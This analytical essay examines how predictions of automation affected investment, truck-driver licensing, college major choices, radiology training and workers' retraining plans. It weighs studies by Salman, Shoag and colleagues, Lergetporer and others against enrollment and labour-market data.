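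Transport planners mostly left the promises out of their plans. Erick Guerra, a city planning researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, read the long-range transport plans of the 25 largest American metropolitan areas in the mid-2010s and found that only one mentioned self-driving cars. The planners he interviewed knew about the technology but thought its effects were too uncertain to plan around. The promises therefore probably did not change regional budgets much at first, though they may have persuaded politicians to put off projects that never reached a vote.

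Robotaxis reached Nashville eight years after the referendum. Waymo had a little over 100 cars there in September 2026, according to Bloomberg estimates collected in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo's 2,100 or so cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles account for nearly all of its 51,000 daily rides in California, or about 24 rides per car. At that rate, the Nashville fleet would give about 2,400 rides a day, while the city's buses carry roughly ten times as many people. The fleet will grow, but it will also cause more traffic. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California from July to September. In November 2024, before the robotaxis arrived, Nashville's voters approved a cheaper plan for better bus service and sidewalks by about two to one.

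### Was the early investment a mistake?

A company that spent heavily to be ready in 2020 would have waited years for customers even if its engineers had succeeded. At a 10% annual return, a dollar received in 2026 was worth only 56 cents in 2020. Investors lost far more by choosing the wrong company than by choosing the wrong year. In 2021 they valued Cruise and Waymo at about $30 billion each. By February 2026, money put into Waymo at that valuation had roughly tripled, allowing for the new shares issued since, while almost all the money put into Cruise was gone. An investor who had split a sum equally between the two would have made about 50%. An investor who had split it equally among Waymo, Cruise and Argo would have little more than broken even, without counting what the money could have earned elsewhere over those five years.

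The spending may have helped make the technology work. Waymo improved slowly at first and needed funding throughout. As Kothari notes, its cars took ten years to drive their first 10 million miles on public roads and little more than one year to drive the next 10 million. Failed programs also supplied engineers to other projects. Aurora took on Uber's, and GM moved Cruise's to work on the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars. The rush of companies also created a market for sensor makers such as Velodyne, in which Ford invested $75 million in 2016.

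The most successful program depended least on the promises. Google started the project that became Waymo seven years before the 2016 rush and funded it from advertising profits. Waymo also designed many of its own sensors, so it probably gained little from what Ford, Lyft or Cruise spent. Most of the companies that joined the race in 2016 dropped out. This suggests that long-term funding mattered much more than investment tied to promised launch dates. That investment may have brought driverless cars forward somewhat, by training engineers and making it easier for Waymo to find outside investors from 2020, but nobody has measured by how much.

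Tesla only partly fits this account. Musk's claim was the least accurate in the table, yet it came just before Tesla raised badly needed cash, and Tesla now has the second-largest robotaxi service in the country. The cash kept its car business going, and car sales then paid for the driving software. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, part of which depends on having a million robotaxis in operation, the number he had promised for 2020.

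## Did driverless vehicles keep people out of truck driving before they arrived?

Driverless cars probably put some people off truck driving before any truck ran without a driver, but the evidence can't show how many. The rising age of new truckers is consistent with this, but younger people may have stayed away for other reasons. Salman looked for a more direct link by studying whether people who lived near Waymo's robotaxis, or had friends who did, became less likely to hold a heavy-truck license. Robotaxis don't compete with truckers for freight, so any effect would have to come from what people expected to happen next.

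Salman measured contact with working robotaxis, directly or through friends, rather than belief in company claims. People might react to a robotaxi on the street even if they had ignored the companies' promises, because it is better evidence than a press release. A fall in licenses would therefore show that people act on expected automation, but not that announcements created the expectation.

### Californian zip codes with robotaxis

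Salman used Waymo's published maps to list 136 zip codes in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin where the public could order a driverless ride at some point from 2017 to 2024. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave him the number of active licenses in each California zip code from 2012 to 2025. About 550,000 of the 28 million licenses were Class A, the kind a driver needs for a heavy tractor-trailer.

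He compared the Class A share of all licenses in Californian zip codes that got Waymo with the share in zip codes in the same county that never did. The gap hardly changed before the robotaxis came. Afterwards, the share fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in the Waymo zip codes relative to the others. Among the Waymo zip codes, those with more trips from 2022 to 2024 also had a lower share of truckers in 2025, though the link weakened once he controlled for income, education and other local differences.

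That is a very large fall, between 21% and 36% of the average share across Californian zip codes, which was 2.81%. In a tenth of zip codes the share was 0.46% or less, so it could not have fallen by 0.6 points relative to other zip codes unless the share rose elsewhere. Waymo also started in dense, expensive districts, which probably had fewer truckers than average.

The share also seems to have fallen too fast for discouragement alone to explain. California licenses generally last five years, so in an average zip code, licenses equal to about 0.56 points of the share come up for renewal each year. Even if nobody renewed or newly applied, the share would take one to two years to fall by 0.6 to 1 point. But a trucker who moves away leaves the local count as soon as he reports his new address.

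Truckers moving out may therefore explain part of the result. Comparing zip codes within a county removes anything that affected the whole county, and Salman allowed for trends that differed with an area's density, earnings and education. He got a similar result using the number of Class A licenses instead of their share, so the share did not fall just because more car drivers moved in. But these checks don't rule out that truckers left because rents rose faster in the districts Waymo chose, or because the pandemic changed who lived there. The comparison is weakest in San Francisco, which is its own county, because Waymo served most of the city by 2024 and few zip codes without robotaxis remained for comparison.

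### New Yorkers with friends in San Francisco

Salman's second test avoids the problem of where Waymo chose to operate by looking at New York State, which had no robotaxi service. He used an index that Facebook's parent company publishes of how likely people in any two places are to be Facebook friends. For each New York zip code, he worked out how much of its friendship network led to places with Waymo:

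robotaxi ties = friendship links to zip codes with Waymo ÷ friendship links to all zip codes

The links are adjusted for the number of Facebook users in each place. When Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2021, a Brooklyn neighborhood whose residents had many friends there had a jump in its measured ties to places with driverless vehicles, although nothing had changed on Brooklyn's streets.

New York's records cover 211,147 Class A licenses issued from 2015 to 2023, and the main analysis uses 270 zip codes. An increase of one standard deviation in a zip code's robotaxi ties, roughly the typical difference between zip codes, lowered the Class A share of newly issued licenses by 0.23 percentage points the following year. That is about 9% of the average share, which was 2.69%.

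Two checks support Salman's reading. He matched each zip code with Waymo to a similar one elsewhere in the country that had no robotaxis, and having friends in those places made no statistically significant difference. With all his controls included, he also found no fall in the number of people holding Class B licenses, who mostly drive buses and local trucks. If people in well-connected neighborhoods had been turning away from blue-collar work in general, that number should have fallen too.

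The checks can't rule out every difference between people with friends in San Francisco and people without. Zip codes with stronger ties had more graduates (15% against 12%) and higher earnings (about $43,300 against $39,900), so their residents may have had better alternatives when trucking slumped in 2022. No matched city has a technology industry like San Francisco's, so friends in San Francisco may also have passed on news about AI in general or about other jobs.

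The estimated size of the effect also varies. When Salman compared year-to-year changes instead, a one-standard-deviation increase in ties lowered the share by only 0.10 points. With this method, he could not detect a response to the 2017 launch near Phoenix. For the same increase in ties, the share fell by an estimated 0.07 points after the 2021 expansion and 0.88 points after the 2022 expansion.

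Among drivers aged 42 and under, the fall was 0.41 points, nearly twice the fall among all drivers. The theory of obsolescence rents would predict a larger fall among younger drivers, but the margin of error runs from about 0.04 to 0.78 points, so the effect on them may be no larger than the effect on everyone. Salman also suggests that the difference could arise because younger people see more about self-driving cars online.

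New York's records don't distinguish first licenses from renewals, so a trucker who lets his license lapse lowers the count as much as a newcomer who never applies. Salman thinks most of the change came from newcomers, but the data can't confirm it.

### Did the country lose 180,000 drivers?

Salman applied the 9% to the country's roughly two million heavy-truck drivers and got a loss of about 180,000. But the 9% is the drop in licenses issued in one year, and New York licenses last eight years. If about an eighth of truckers get or renew a license each year, a 9% drop for one year would reduce the number of license holders by only 1.1%, or about 22,500 people nationally. The loss would reach 180,000 only if the lower rate lasted eight years.

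Salman found a similar figure in his own national check, which used the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robotaxi ties reduced truck drivers' share of the local workforce by 1.2%, or about 24,000 of the two million truck drivers. He notes that the data ended in 2021 and included delivery drivers, either of which could make the effect look smaller.

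Both calculations also treat a difference between places as a national loss. Long-haul carriers can recruit almost anywhere because their drivers spend weeks on the road. If fewer people in Brooklyn apply, a carrier can hire more in Ohio, which creates a difference between the two places without changing the number of truckers nationally.

The estimate could also be too low, because comparing places misses any nationwide effect of headlines about driverless trucks. Salman acknowledges that such public news may have mattered more than news from friends. The national loss could therefore be close to zero or well above 180,000, and his method can't narrow that range.

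In *Driverless?*, a report based on interviews with engineers, trucking companies and drivers, Viscelli (2018) estimated that automation threatened about 294,000 long-distance jobs, not the 2.1 million in many headlines. He expected driverless trucks to take over highway stretches while people continued to drive in cities, load freight and deal with customers. He also thought that cheaper freight and online shopping might create more local driving jobs than automation destroyed, though the new jobs would pay less. A loss of 180,000 drivers would equal about three fifths of the jobs he thought at risk. Fear of automation could probably have had that much effect only if it had spread to people whose likely jobs were fairly safe.

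### What worried drivers did

Salman also looked at people who were already driving. In the national survey, drivers in areas with one standard deviation more robotaxi ties worked 12 minutes longer a week, earned about 2.6% more and were slightly less likely to have a mortgage. He suggests they were saving in case they lost their jobs and avoiding long-term debt. Twelve minutes is 0.4% of a 45-hour week, so longer hours explain little of the extra pay. Truckers may have demanded more money for the risk, or the worst-paid drivers may have left.

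These results are weaker than those on licenses. The mortgage result was only marginally significant, and the figures for hours and earnings reflect only the Phoenix launch, to which New Yorkers hardly responded. Salman also used shopping records from 2,365 households headed by men in driving and related occupations. After the San Francisco launch, households in areas with stronger ties spent $2.60 (15%) more a month on alcohol and tobacco, which he reads as a sign of anxiety. No other occupation group showed a significant increase, but only about half the workers in the driving group drive for a living, and the rest include factory workers.

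Working longer in a threatened job makes sense for someone who expects to lose it. Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, found that the truck drivers most worried about automation were also the most likely to be seeking endorsements, which are extra permissions on a license, for example to haul hazardous materials. Seeking an endorsement looks like an even stronger commitment to trucking than working longer.

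Shoag and colleagues explain this with a game between a younger and an older driver in a shrinking trade. Each can invest in more qualifications, stay without investing, or leave for community college, which offers low-cost two-year degrees. A trucking job is worth 3, and investing costs 1. If only one driver invests, he gets the job and the other gets nothing. If both invest or both stay, each can expect half a job, worth 1.5. Both drivers overestimate the cost of college, so it seems to be worth 0 to the younger driver and −2 to the older one. In each cell below, the younger driver's payoff comes first.

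| Older driver's choice | Younger driver invests | Younger driver stays | Younger driver goes to college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Stay | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| College | 2, −2 | 3, −2 | 0, −2 |

If neither invests, each gets 1.5, but either could get 2 by investing. Once one invests, the other gets 0 by staying and 0.5 by investing too. Both end up investing and getting 0.5, though both would have been better off if neither had invested. Shoag and colleagues call this an arms race.

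Then the drivers learn what college really costs, which makes it worth 3 more to each of them.

| Older driver's choice | Younger driver invests | Younger driver stays | Younger driver goes to college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Stay | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |
| College | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

College now gives the younger driver 3 whatever the older driver does, while trucking gives him that much only if the older driver leaves. So the younger driver goes to college, and the older one stays as the only driver. Each gets 3, as much as before the decline.

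The paper's text reverses the roles, with the younger driver staying and the older one retraining. In the printed matrix, that outcome would not last, because the older driver would get 1 but could get 2 by investing. The matrix also fits the economics better, since a younger worker has more years to benefit from a degree. It does contain an error, as the payoff when both invest should still be 0.5 each, but correcting it doesn't change the outcome.

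### Eight drivers out of nineteen

The survey behind this argument is small. Interviewers approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas, and 506 completed a short interview. Of those, 123 answered an online questionnaire, 27 of them only in part. Two interviewers at the Texas stop invented data, and the survey firm dismissed them and recruited more drivers there.

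Shoag and colleagues classed 29% of the drivers as very concerned. These drivers said they were very worried about driverless vehicles, expected them to outnumber human drivers within ten years, or expected far fewer trucking jobs by then. About half of those who answered a question on college thought a single course would cost more than $600, when the average student pays close to nothing after financial aid. The published estimates imply these numbers of drivers seeking more endorsements:

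| | Thought a course cost under $600 | All other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 2 of 17 | 8 of 19 |
| Less concerned | 6 of 30 | 6 of 57 |

Ten of the 36 very concerned drivers were seeking endorsements (28%), compared with 12 of the other 87 (14%). That gap is not quite large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. The difference that supports the theory, 8 of 19 compared with 2 of 17, could have disappeared if a few drivers had answered differently.

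Shoag and colleagues probably counted drivers who skipped the price question as thinking college was expensive, which would put them in the right-hand column. Only 38% of the 123 drivers are in the left-hand column, although about half of those who answered named a figure under $600.

Other survey answers are some evidence against an arms race. Drivers who expected trucking jobs to disappear quickly were 41 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the trade for more than five years. Those who expected their earnings to grow were 51 points more likely to say they would stay that long. A driver who plans to leave might still add an endorsement now, since it may help him earn more in the meantime.

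Cheap college might not persuade many drivers to leave. Shoag and colleagues estimated that a 35-year-old could expect future earnings worth $718,700 today as a trucker, $580,800 with a two-year degree and $461,700 with only a high school diploma. If half of all trucking jobs vanish and drivers who lose out earn a high school graduate's pay, staying is worth $590,200 on average, or $585,200 after spending $5,000 on endorsements. That beats free college by only $4,400, less than 1%, so a cautious driver might well choose college. With a 48% chance of keeping a trucking job, college would be slightly better even for a driver who didn't mind risk.

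The survey doesn't contradict Salman's results on licenses, because the two cover different people. The truckers in the survey had been driving for an average of 16 years, and a quarter-million-dollar premium over a high school graduate's earnings is a good reason to keep a job. A newcomer would have to pay for training before earning any of that premium. Fear of automation could therefore keep newcomers out while encouraging experienced drivers to stay, as truckers' ages also suggest.

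### Is there a driver shortage to explain?

If fear of automation kept many people out of trucking, employers should have had trouble hiring. The American Trucking Associations has said for years that they have trouble finding enough drivers. Air Freight News' *ATA* (2022) reports that the group estimated the shortage at 78,000 drivers in 2022 by comparing the number of drivers with the number it thought freight demand required. Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019) cites the group's earlier forecast that the shortage would reach 174,000 by 2026.

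The driver shortage itself is disputed. Burks and Monaco (2018), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, concluded that trucking works about as well as other blue-collar labor markets. They found that the market tends to be tight but that nothing stops people from entering or leaving it, so higher pay should bring in more drivers over time. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, says the real shortage is of decent pay and treatment, according to Lockridge (2019), in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage*. In *The Churn* (2025), the association blames the deregulation of trucking in 1980, which brought in thousands of non-union carriers and weakened drivers' bargaining power.

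High turnover can make a company seem short of drivers even when the country has enough. At large carriers that haul full trailers for one customer at a time, annual turnover is around 90%, according to FreightWaves' *The 'Great Driver Shortage' Myth* (2025). A company with 100 trucks would have to hire about 90 drivers a year to keep them all moving, even if every driver who quit went straight to a competitor. These carriers pay less than companies such as UPS, and their drivers spend long periods away from home, so turnover could be high even if automation had no effect.

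The shortage theory fits poorly with the years in which Salman found the clearest fall in licenses. Freight demand slumped after the pandemic boom, and FreightWaves reports that more than 35,000 trucking companies closed in 2023. FleetOwner's *Lawsuit crisis surges as economy continues to dominate trucking industry concerns* reports that by October 2025 the shortage was no longer among the industry's ten biggest concerns. That month Bob Costello, the trucking association's chief economist, said the country's problem was much more with the quality of drivers than with their number, according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025). The association had forecast a shortage of 174,000 drivers for 2026.

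Drivers became scarce again in 2026. A survey reported in *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) found carriers more worried about finding and keeping drivers than about the economy. Fleets expected to raise pay, according to FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives’ watch lists* (2026). The theory of obsolescence rents predicts scarce recruits and rising pay, but by 2026 Aurora already had driverless trucks on Texas highways.

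However, the federal government was removing drivers at the same time. It has taken more than 33,000 off the road since April 2025 for failing English tests, according to *The Trump administration has removed 33,000 truck drivers from roads* (Rogelberg, 2026). A rule completed in February 2026 also bars most foreign drivers without permanent residence from getting or renewing a commercial license. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites the government's estimate that about 194,000 of the 200,000 people with such licenses will be unable to renew them over the next five years. The rule alone could remove more drivers than Salman's extrapolation attributes to robotaxis.

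It can't explain his results, because his New York records end in June 2023 and his California records in June 2025, but it will make them harder to check with newer data. The federal trucking regulator, FMCSA (2026), has withheld $160 million from California and $73 million from New York for failing to revoke licenses it considers illegal. As the two states comply, the number of commercial licenses will fall fastest where many immigrant drivers live, including parts of the cities where people are most likely to have seen a robotaxi or know someone who has.

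## Do students and workers change their training because AI is expected to replace jobs?

Many students say AI has made them reconsider what to study, but enrollment records show a large move away from only one subject, computing. Like a would-be trucker, a student choosing a degree must commit to a field without knowing what it will look like in ten years. Students' choices are better documented, because colleges report how many people study each subject. But these records don't show why students moved, and computing has had enough trouble since 2022 to lose students even without forecasts about AI.

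### What students say

In October 2025, the polling firm Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an American education charity, surveyed 3,801 US college students online. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*, 47% had thought a great deal (14%) or a fair amount (33%) about changing their major because of AI's possible effect on jobs. Another 16% said they had already changed, including 21% of men and 12% of women. Switching was more common among students pursuing two-year associate degrees (19%) than bachelor's degrees (13%), according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*.

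Gallup's figure for switching because of AI is probably too high. Gallup recruited students from a panel that people choose to join, and it asked them about AI rather than letting them give their own reasons. Switching is also common in any year. In 2017 the US Department of Education reported that about a third of bachelor's students changed their major within three years of starting. Students who switched for other reasons, such as failing calculus, might well cite AI when a pollster suggests it.

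Gallup did not ask which way students had moved between subjects. A quarter of technology students said they had changed subject because of AI. If Gallup recorded students' current subjects, these students had moved into technology or from one technology subject to another. About one in seven students said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for going to college.

### Three ways of counting

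Researchers who used enrollment data reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis in which computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering gained about 3% on average. Goldman's economists scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would displace people in the jobs their recent graduates had taken. They found no link between that risk and enrollment before 2024–25.

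Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that enrollment in the 20% of degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. They measured exposure by linking degrees to graduates' jobs and scoring those jobs by how many tasks AI could do or help with.

Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, extracted tasks such as "analyze data" and "write essays" from course descriptions at 1,019 US colleges and compared them with the tasks that language models can help with. Enrollment in more and less exposed fields followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Afterwards, enrollment in the more exposed fields declined slightly relative to the less exposed ones.

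| | What it counts | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Lichtenberg | Students in each major | 2025–26 against the year before | Computer science and programming each down over 10% |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Students in each major | 2017 to 2025 | Most exposed fifth of degrees up 8% |
| Light | Enrollment in undergraduate courses | 2022–23 to 2025–26 | About 1.5% lower for each standard deviation of exposure |

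Engineering accounts for much of the disagreement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag classify it as highly exposed because AI can help with many of an engineer's tasks, while Lichtenberg describes it as less exposed. A student who switches from computer science to engineering is therefore moving away from AI exposure under Lichtenberg's classification but not under Eckhardt and Goldschlag's.

The comparison starts in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, so early growth could hide a later fall. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared only 2024 and 2025, more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. They also found that the most exposed degrees lead to the highest pay, which gives students a good reason to stay in them.

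Light's figure is small partly because he counts everyone in a course, so a biology student who takes one programming class counts toward computer science. But exposure could not explain the fall in computing even without that difference in counting. Light finds that computer science is about one standard deviation more exposed than sociology, so his estimate implies that it should have lost about 1.5% relative to sociology over three years. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that computing majors fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025 alone.

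AI may also attract students to subjects that lead to the jobs it threatens, because it makes the coursework easier. Light's estimate combines this effect with the effect of any fear about jobs, and his data can't separate the two.

### Computing in 2026

Computing enrollment has continued to decline. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrollment in computer and information science this fall was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges, 12.3% lower at two-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students. Total enrollment hardly changed, and enrollment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The fall figures are preliminary, but the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reported declines of 8.4% at four-year colleges and 11.2% at two-year colleges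 in the spring.

A 12.4% fall in enrollment in one year implies a much larger fall among new students, students leaving partway through, or both. If a four-year degree had 100 students in each year and nobody dropped out or switched, the new class would have to shrink to about 50 for the total to fall by 12.4%, from 400 to about 350. Some of the actual fall must come from people leaving. Among bachelor's students who started in fall 2024, 85% of those in computer science returned to college for a second year, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering.

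Some of the decline in computing enrollment may come from students choosing related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* counted nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by fall 2025, and federal statistics classify both outside computer and information science. Light ranks statistics and data science with computer science as the fields most exposed to language models, so a student who switches between them is still in a highly exposed field. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists costs and new limits on federal graduate loans, along with uncertainty about AI, as explanations for the graduate figures.

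British computing courses have also shrunk, though by less. BCS's *Demand for UK computing degrees in 2025* counted 31,670 UK students starting computing degrees that year, 3% fewer than in 2024 but still the second-highest number on record. Adamson's *Computing's pipeline problem is more nuanced than headlines suggest* reports that universities accepted 7% fewer computing students in 2026, while acceptances in all subjects rose by 2%. UCAS (2026), the UK's university admissions service, had reported 13,960 fewer applications to computing than a year earlier and 33,640 more to engineering and technology, a rise of about 16%. Most applicants can list five courses, so the fall in computing applications might represent only about 2,800 people.

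Adamson, writing for BCS, the professional body for computing, argues that young people are taking other routes into computing work. Digital technology apprenticeships in England grew by 17% in 2024/25, and passes in Digital Support Services, a technical qualification for teenagers, rose by 56% in 2026. BCS accredits most British computing degrees, so it has an interest in presenting the field as healthy. But an apprenticeship is a sensible choice for someone unsure about the future of programming, because apprentices earn from the start and the route takes less time than a degree followed by a job search.

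### Claims, jobs and the end of a boom

Students could be leaving computing because companies say AI will do the work, because recent graduates can't find jobs, or because a long boom drew in more people than the field could employ. They could also have tried AI coding tools and decided for themselves that AI will do the work. That would be an effect of the technology rather than of the announcements, since the tools already write a great deal of code.

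There is some direct evidence that company claims reach students. For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 computer science students at the University of Toronto. One undergraduate who had wanted to be a developer was worried by "news that big tech companies are letting go of developers". Before the interviews, 28 students completed a survey. Their average agreement, out of 7, was 4.54 that AI made them anxious about their careers and 3.21 that they had left a field or considered leaving one because of it. They agreed most strongly that AI had pushed them to learn new skills (4.82). But the study recruited people who were still studying computer science, so it missed anyone the news had driven out.

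Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrollment in business and engineering rose between 2024 and 2025, even though 54% of business students and 52% of engineering students in the Gallup survey had thought at least a fair amount about changing majors. Goldman also put management and quantitative methods among the majors with the highest risk of displacement. If claims about office work in general were driving students' choices, business enrollment should have fallen too.

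A weak job market for programmers fits the enrollment pattern better. Job postings for software developers began falling in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, about twice the rate for art history graduates. Pierfrancesco Mei, the Goldman economist, noted that students usually take a few years to respond to the job market because they first have to see how older students fare. A market that weakened in 2022 would then lower enrollment in about 2025, which is when it fell.

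Light found that computer science's share of enrollment fell in 2025–26 after growing for about twenty years. The end of a boom could also explain the timing, because booms attract people who care more about the salary than the subject, and they are the most likely to go elsewhere when hiring slows.

Claims about programming may still have made the fall in computing enrollment steeper. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Students heard this while hiring was weak, and news of AI may have led them to think the slump was permanent. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they believed such forecasts, in which case the claims affected students through the job market. The fall is too concentrated in computing for general forecasts about AI to explain most of it, but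 no enrollment data can separate the effect of claims about coding from the effect of a weak job market for coders.

### Computing after 2000

American students had turned away from computing once before, and then too both a slump in the industry and a forecast of job losses could explain it. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and thousands of internet companies failed over the next two years. In November 2002 the research firm Forrester forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015, including about 473,000 in computing. Newspapers and politicians repeated the forecast throughout the 2004 presidential campaign.

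The Computing Research Association counted 15,958 new computer science majors in fall 2000 and 7,915 in fall 2007 in its survey of American departments that award doctorates in computing. All American colleges together awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and about 38,000 in 2009. Light notes that, as of 2025–26, the recent fall in computer science's share of enrollment was far smaller than the one after the dot-com crash.

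The crash must have started the decline, because students' interest was already dropping before Forrester published its forecast. Offshoring may have prolonged it. By 2006 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, found that the US had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom. It estimated that offshoring would eliminate at most 2 to 3% of those jobs a year, fewer than the field was likely to create. Yet the number of new majors stayed low, which is hard to explain by the job market alone. Students may have believed the forecast, or they may have been slow to notice that hiring had recovered.

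Companies did move a great deal of programming abroad in those years, as forecast. Students' mistake seems to have been assuming that sending work to India would leave less to do at home. Those who chose computing in 2005 anyway joined a field with half as many newcomers as five years earlier, and employers later competed hard for them. As the theory of obsolescence rents predicts, the people who ignored the alarm benefited most from it.

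### Radiology after 2016

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, faced a forecast of automation but no job-market crash. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton worked part-time for Google but was not announcing a product.

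Some medical students say AI has made them less likely to choose radiology. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools in a study published in 2020, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty. In a 2019 survey of 322 Canadian students, Gong and colleagues found that 29% expected AI to replace radiologists, but 68% expected it to reduce demand for them. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI would stop them. German students worried less, with 83% of 263 students in a 2019 study by Pinto dos Santos and colleagues rejecting the idea that AI would replace radiologists.

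Students who took these surveys may have cared more about AI than their classmates, and calling a career less attractive doesn't commit them to avoiding it. The training figures show no mass departure from radiology. American medical students avoided the field in the early 2010s, when new radiologists struggled to find work, and returned as hiring recovered, despite Hinton's forecast. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Hospitals and public funding determine the number of places, and there are more applicants than places. Another applicant usually replaces a student who loses interest, so the forecast may have changed who became a radiologist but not the number of radiologists.

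Demand for radiologists grew because doctors were ordering more scans, and the number of training places did not keep up. Average pay for radiologists in the US reached about $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had about 30% fewer radiologists than it needed. The rise in pay was probably not an obsolescence rent, because there is little sign that fear of AI reduced the number of recruits.

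Hinton was right that the software would improve. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. But a study at three hospitals found that reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time. If software did all the reading and the rest of the work stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that, and cheaper, faster reading encourages doctors to order more scans. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

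If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage of radiologists would now be much worse. A doctor who began radiology training in the United States in 2017 finished in about 2022, so cutting training places because of his five-year forecast would have reduced the number of new radiologists just as the forecast proved wrong.

### Telling workers how automatable their jobs are

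Lergetporer and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,012 German workers in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. They asked workers what share of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do. They then gave a random group the Federal Employment Agency's figure for their occupation, which was based on experts' task-by-task judgments of what existing technology could fully automate. Among workers in highly automatable occupations, the median guess was 30%, while the agency's median figure was 75%.

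Everyone then estimated the chance that they would take a training course of at least 120 hours within two years, and the chance that they would retrain for another occupation. They also said how much of their pay they would give up during training. The table shows how the answers differed between people who had seen the figure and people who had not.

| | Without the figure | Change, all workers | Change, occupations at least 50% automatable |
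|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own tasks they thought automatable | 26.8% | +5.1 points | +12.9 points |
| Chance of further training | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Chance of retraining for another occupation | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of pay they would give up | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

The effects are real but small. For someone earning €3,000 a month, the average change in the last row is €39 a month. Workers in less automatable occupations barely changed their plans, as one would expect, since the figure was close to what they had already assumed. However, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant after Lergetporer and colleagues allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. People over 60 and people qualified to enter university did not respond.

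Learning how automatable their occupation was changed workers' survey answers more than their actions. At the end of the survey, Lergetporer and colleagues offered everyone information about training courses and how to pay for them. Only 38.6% chose to see it, and people who had learned how automatable their occupation was were no more likely to do so. Knowing the risk of automation also doesn't remove the obstacles to training that workers reported. About 45% of all respondents said money kept them from training, and as many cited a lack of support from their employer.

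The workers who became more willing to retrain did not choose safer occupations. The jobs they named were about as automatable as those named by people who had not been told how automatable their own occupation was, and workers in the most threatened occupations tended to name lower-paid jobs. Lergetporer and colleagues had told them about their own occupation but no others, so they had little basis for choosing a safer one. Workers whose company warns them about AI have the same problem unless it also tells them which jobs it expects to need.

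General news seems to have less effect than personal news. In a 2022 experiment described by Lergetporer and colleagues, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg told people that automation had not reduced the total number of jobs. Participants worried less but did not change their stated plans for work. If the same holds for bad news, an executive's prediction about office jobs in general should lead fewer people into training than a figure for their own occupation. A figure from an employment agency is also easier to trust than one from an employer with pay talks coming up.

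*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment on white-collar work with German tax advisors. Information about automation raised the advisors' estimates of their own chance of changing occupation by 1.38 percentage points and made them more likely to plan training for their staff.

### From intentions to training

In a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% feared losing their job to technology, and those workers were more willing to retrain, according to the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*. The fear may not be the cause, because ambitious people may both follow news about technology and like taking courses.

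Studies of what worried workers do are less encouraging. *How Do Workers React to Increased Job Loss Fears?* finds that people who become more afraid of losing their job are more likely to change employer or occupation, but no more likely to train. The study covers fear from any source, including imports, unemployment and robots. Its result makes sense if training is expensive and workers can't tell which skills will last, because a new job brings in money immediately. The worried truck drivers who sought extra license endorsements did invest in skills, but for the same threatened trade.

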